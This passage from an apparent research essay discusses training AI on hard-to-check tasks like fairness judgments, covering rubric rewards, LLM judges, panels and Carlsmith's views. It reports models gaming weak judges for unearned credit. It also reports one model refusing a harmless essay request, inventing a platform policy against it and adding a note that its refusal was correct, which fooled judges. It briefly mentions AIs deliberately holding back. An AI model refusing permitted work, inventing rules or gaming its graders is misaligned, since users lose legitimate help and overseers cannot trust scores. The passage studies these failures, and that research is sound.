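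Giving the model a reference answer when it wrote the rubric raised scores by about 4 points. Medicine has such answers, but for the question of whether a charge is fair, somebody would have to choose whose essay counts as the reference.

Rubrics can also be combined with outcomes. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which using checked answers for closed problems and rubrics for open questions together worked better than using either alone.

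### How models exploit rubrics and judges

In the main comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the HealthBench answers, so a model that had learned to fool it would also have scored well on the test. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), a group that includes some of the same researchers, later examined this risk in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a similar model using either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge, and had three frontier models recheck the grading. At regular intervals, they counted the rubric items for which the model had newly received credit that all three frontier models rejected.

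| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the new behavior the model learned from the weak judge was ways to get credit it hadn't earned. The judge gave credit to answers that met only half of a two-part item, only implied the required point, or covered the right topic without making the specific claim. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

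Some problems remained even with a better judge. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, and under 9% for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what an answer about the charge should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead.

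Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. While training is working, this gap shrinks because the model has learned the rubric's criteria. Within each run, the measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the frontier models' scores, and under the weak judge it stopped improving at about the same time as those scores. A developer can use it to decide when to stop training, but not to detect a poor rubric.

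Judges without fixed checklists can fail more badly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then used each judge to train small models on general requests.

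Every model trained with a judge that didn't reason eventually scored high with that judge while its score from GPT-OSS-120B fell. A larger judge only delayed this. Models trained with the reasoning judges also scored high with GPT-OSS-120B, but the researchers read the answers and found that the high scores were misleading. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, one model refused, invented a platform policy that forbade such essays, and added a note saying its refusal was correct. It did this consistently across more than 100 answers that the researchers inspected.

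The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions several times to target the trick, but the trick still worked on GPT-OSS-120B. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 rated the 8-billion-parameter model's answers above the baseline's about 90% of the time, which placed the smaller model above Gemini 2.5.

Testing the judges beforehand did not predict these failures. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge that used rubrics without reasoning scored 89.7 for agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3. Training with the first led to falling scores, and with the second to high scores for bad answers. A judge's agreement on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how it will score the strange answers that emerge in training.

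A panel forecast avoids this failure because the panel decides without reading the model's answer, and a formula scores the forecast. AI models could even serve as the panel, as long as they don't read the answer either. However, the reward again covers only a number.

### "The panel would say so" and "it is right"

Whatever the scoring method, the user asked whether the charge is fair, but the claim that resolves is "this panel would call the charge fair". The answers can differ greatly. In England in 1850, a wife's wages legally belonged to her husband, and a panel of property owners would probably have called that fair. A model could have predicted the panel's answer perfectly and still been wrong about whether the law was fair. The record model has the same problem, with the traffic authority in place of the panel.

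A forecast of 0.7 also changes its meaning. It may mean that seven in ten panels would call the charge fair, even if every panel member felt certain, which is different from being 70% sure that the charge is fair.

How serious the objection is depends on what one thinks a moral claim is about.

Someone who believes in moral facts can treat the panel's verdicts as evidence of those facts, much as a camera's count is evidence of the number of cars. The danger is predictable error, since a model trained on a panel of car owners will learn their bias along with their insight. Someone can check the camera by counting the cars, but nobody has a separate measure of fairness to check the panel against. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, points out that we can observe where a moral consensus forms, but whether the consensus is right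 is a different question. The believer can still check for errors that any view would condemn, such as verdicts that change depending on which side spoke first.

Even if there are no moral facts for the panel to miss, it doesn't follow that this panel's attitudes should guide this user. Carlsmith writes that people may care about extending their moral concepts in a particular way because it is theirs, even if no way is objectively correct, and that different people might still disagree after reflection. On this view, the developer's mistake would be to present one group's attitudes as everyone's. The model could instead report that most panels of residents would accept the charge and most panels of night workers wouldn't, and let the user decide which group to agree with.

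If rightness is what people would agree on after full consideration, the panel comes closest to measuring it directly, but two days of discussion still falls short of full consideration. A developer can measure part of that gap by giving the same 20 questions to one panel for two days and another for two weeks. Suppose their verdicts differ on eight questions, while two separate two-day panels differ on only two. Then the extra time is changing people's minds, and the two-day verdict is a poor substitute for full consideration. If extra time makes no difference, that is encouraging, though a panel in 1850 might have needed more than two weeks to reach the right verdict.

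### Carlsmith on fields without feedback

Carlsmith has written most directly about why such questions are hard to train on. He uses "conceptual research" for work that neither experiments nor formal methods such as proofs can easily check. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, even though it took a huge conceptual leap, because it made predictions that astronomers could test.

Much conceptual research lacks feedback only because the data come late. Nobody can yet grade a forecast of the next decade, but people can grade older or shorter-term forecasts made in the same way. Carlsmith thinks philosophy, especially ethics, is worse off because that kind of feedback never arrives.

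He also explains why the problem matters outside academic philosophy. People learn words like "honest" and "manipulative" from familiar cases, and philosophy partly involves extending them to unfamiliar ones. An advanced AI that can predict exactly how each way of presenting a choice will affect someone would constantly face new cases of possible manipulation. It couldn't always ask the person, because its wording could determine the answer.

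Carlsmith divides the task into capability and disposition. A capable enough AI will know how people would extend a concept on reflection. He thinks the harder part is getting it to reason that way itself. Training on panel verdicts mostly addresses capability, since it rewards a model for predicting what a panel would say. A model could predict verdicts very well and still use some other standard when it advises a city on whom to charge.

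His proposals combine several sources of evidence:

- Collect examples of excellent human reasoning, especially by people who had to apply a principle to a new case in practice.
- Train neighbouring skills, including the calibration that good forecasting requires.
- Have the best human judges evaluate AI reasoning, since people can often recognise good work they couldn't produce, and then use AI to help them judge work beyond their own level.
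- Study how AIs reason when they have time to reflect on their principles, and use tools that show how they reached a conclusion as well as what it was.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* recommends that developers first automate the parts of AI safety research that experiments and formal methods can check, and then use the results to help with the conceptual parts.

Critics doubt that checking will help as much as this suggests. In the online discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one commenter notes that a person can usually confirm a gap that an AI points out in an argument, but nobody can confirm an AI's report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answers that, unless the AI is deliberately holding back, other sciences have much the same difficulty, and there will be strong commercial pressure to solve it there. His reply is less helpful for fairness, because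 more commercial effort wouldn't produce a reference answer. Another commenter argues that scientists eventually abandon bad ideas because the evidence against them becomes overwhelming, while philosophers can hold bad ideas indefinitely and hire others who share them. If so, a panel of professional philosophers might not be a better reference than the twelve residents.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues discuss tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They argue that when developers optimise AI research against human review, the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues show this effect on a small scale, with the share of undeserved credit rising during training. Bowkis and colleagues add that AIs that share training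 data may make the same mistakes, which is a problem for peer prediction too. They conclude that AIs must learn to do hard-to-judge tasks reliably, either because good habits carry over from tasks people can check or because AI helps people check more. They expect both routes to face new difficulties.
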